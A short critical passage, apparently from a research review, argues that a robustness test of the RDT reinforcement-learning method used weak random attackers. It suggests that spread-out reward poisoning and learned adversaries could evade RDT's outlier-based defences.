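Xu and colleagues used fairly weak attackers in this combined test. The corruption in the training data was random, and the stronger of the two attacks on observations tried several random changes and kept the one that altered the agent's action most. RDT's second and third defences work by finding records that stand out. Ma and colleagues' attack on stored rewards can spread small changes over the whole log, so few records would stand out. A learned adversary could then search the finished policy for weaknesses that random changes miss.
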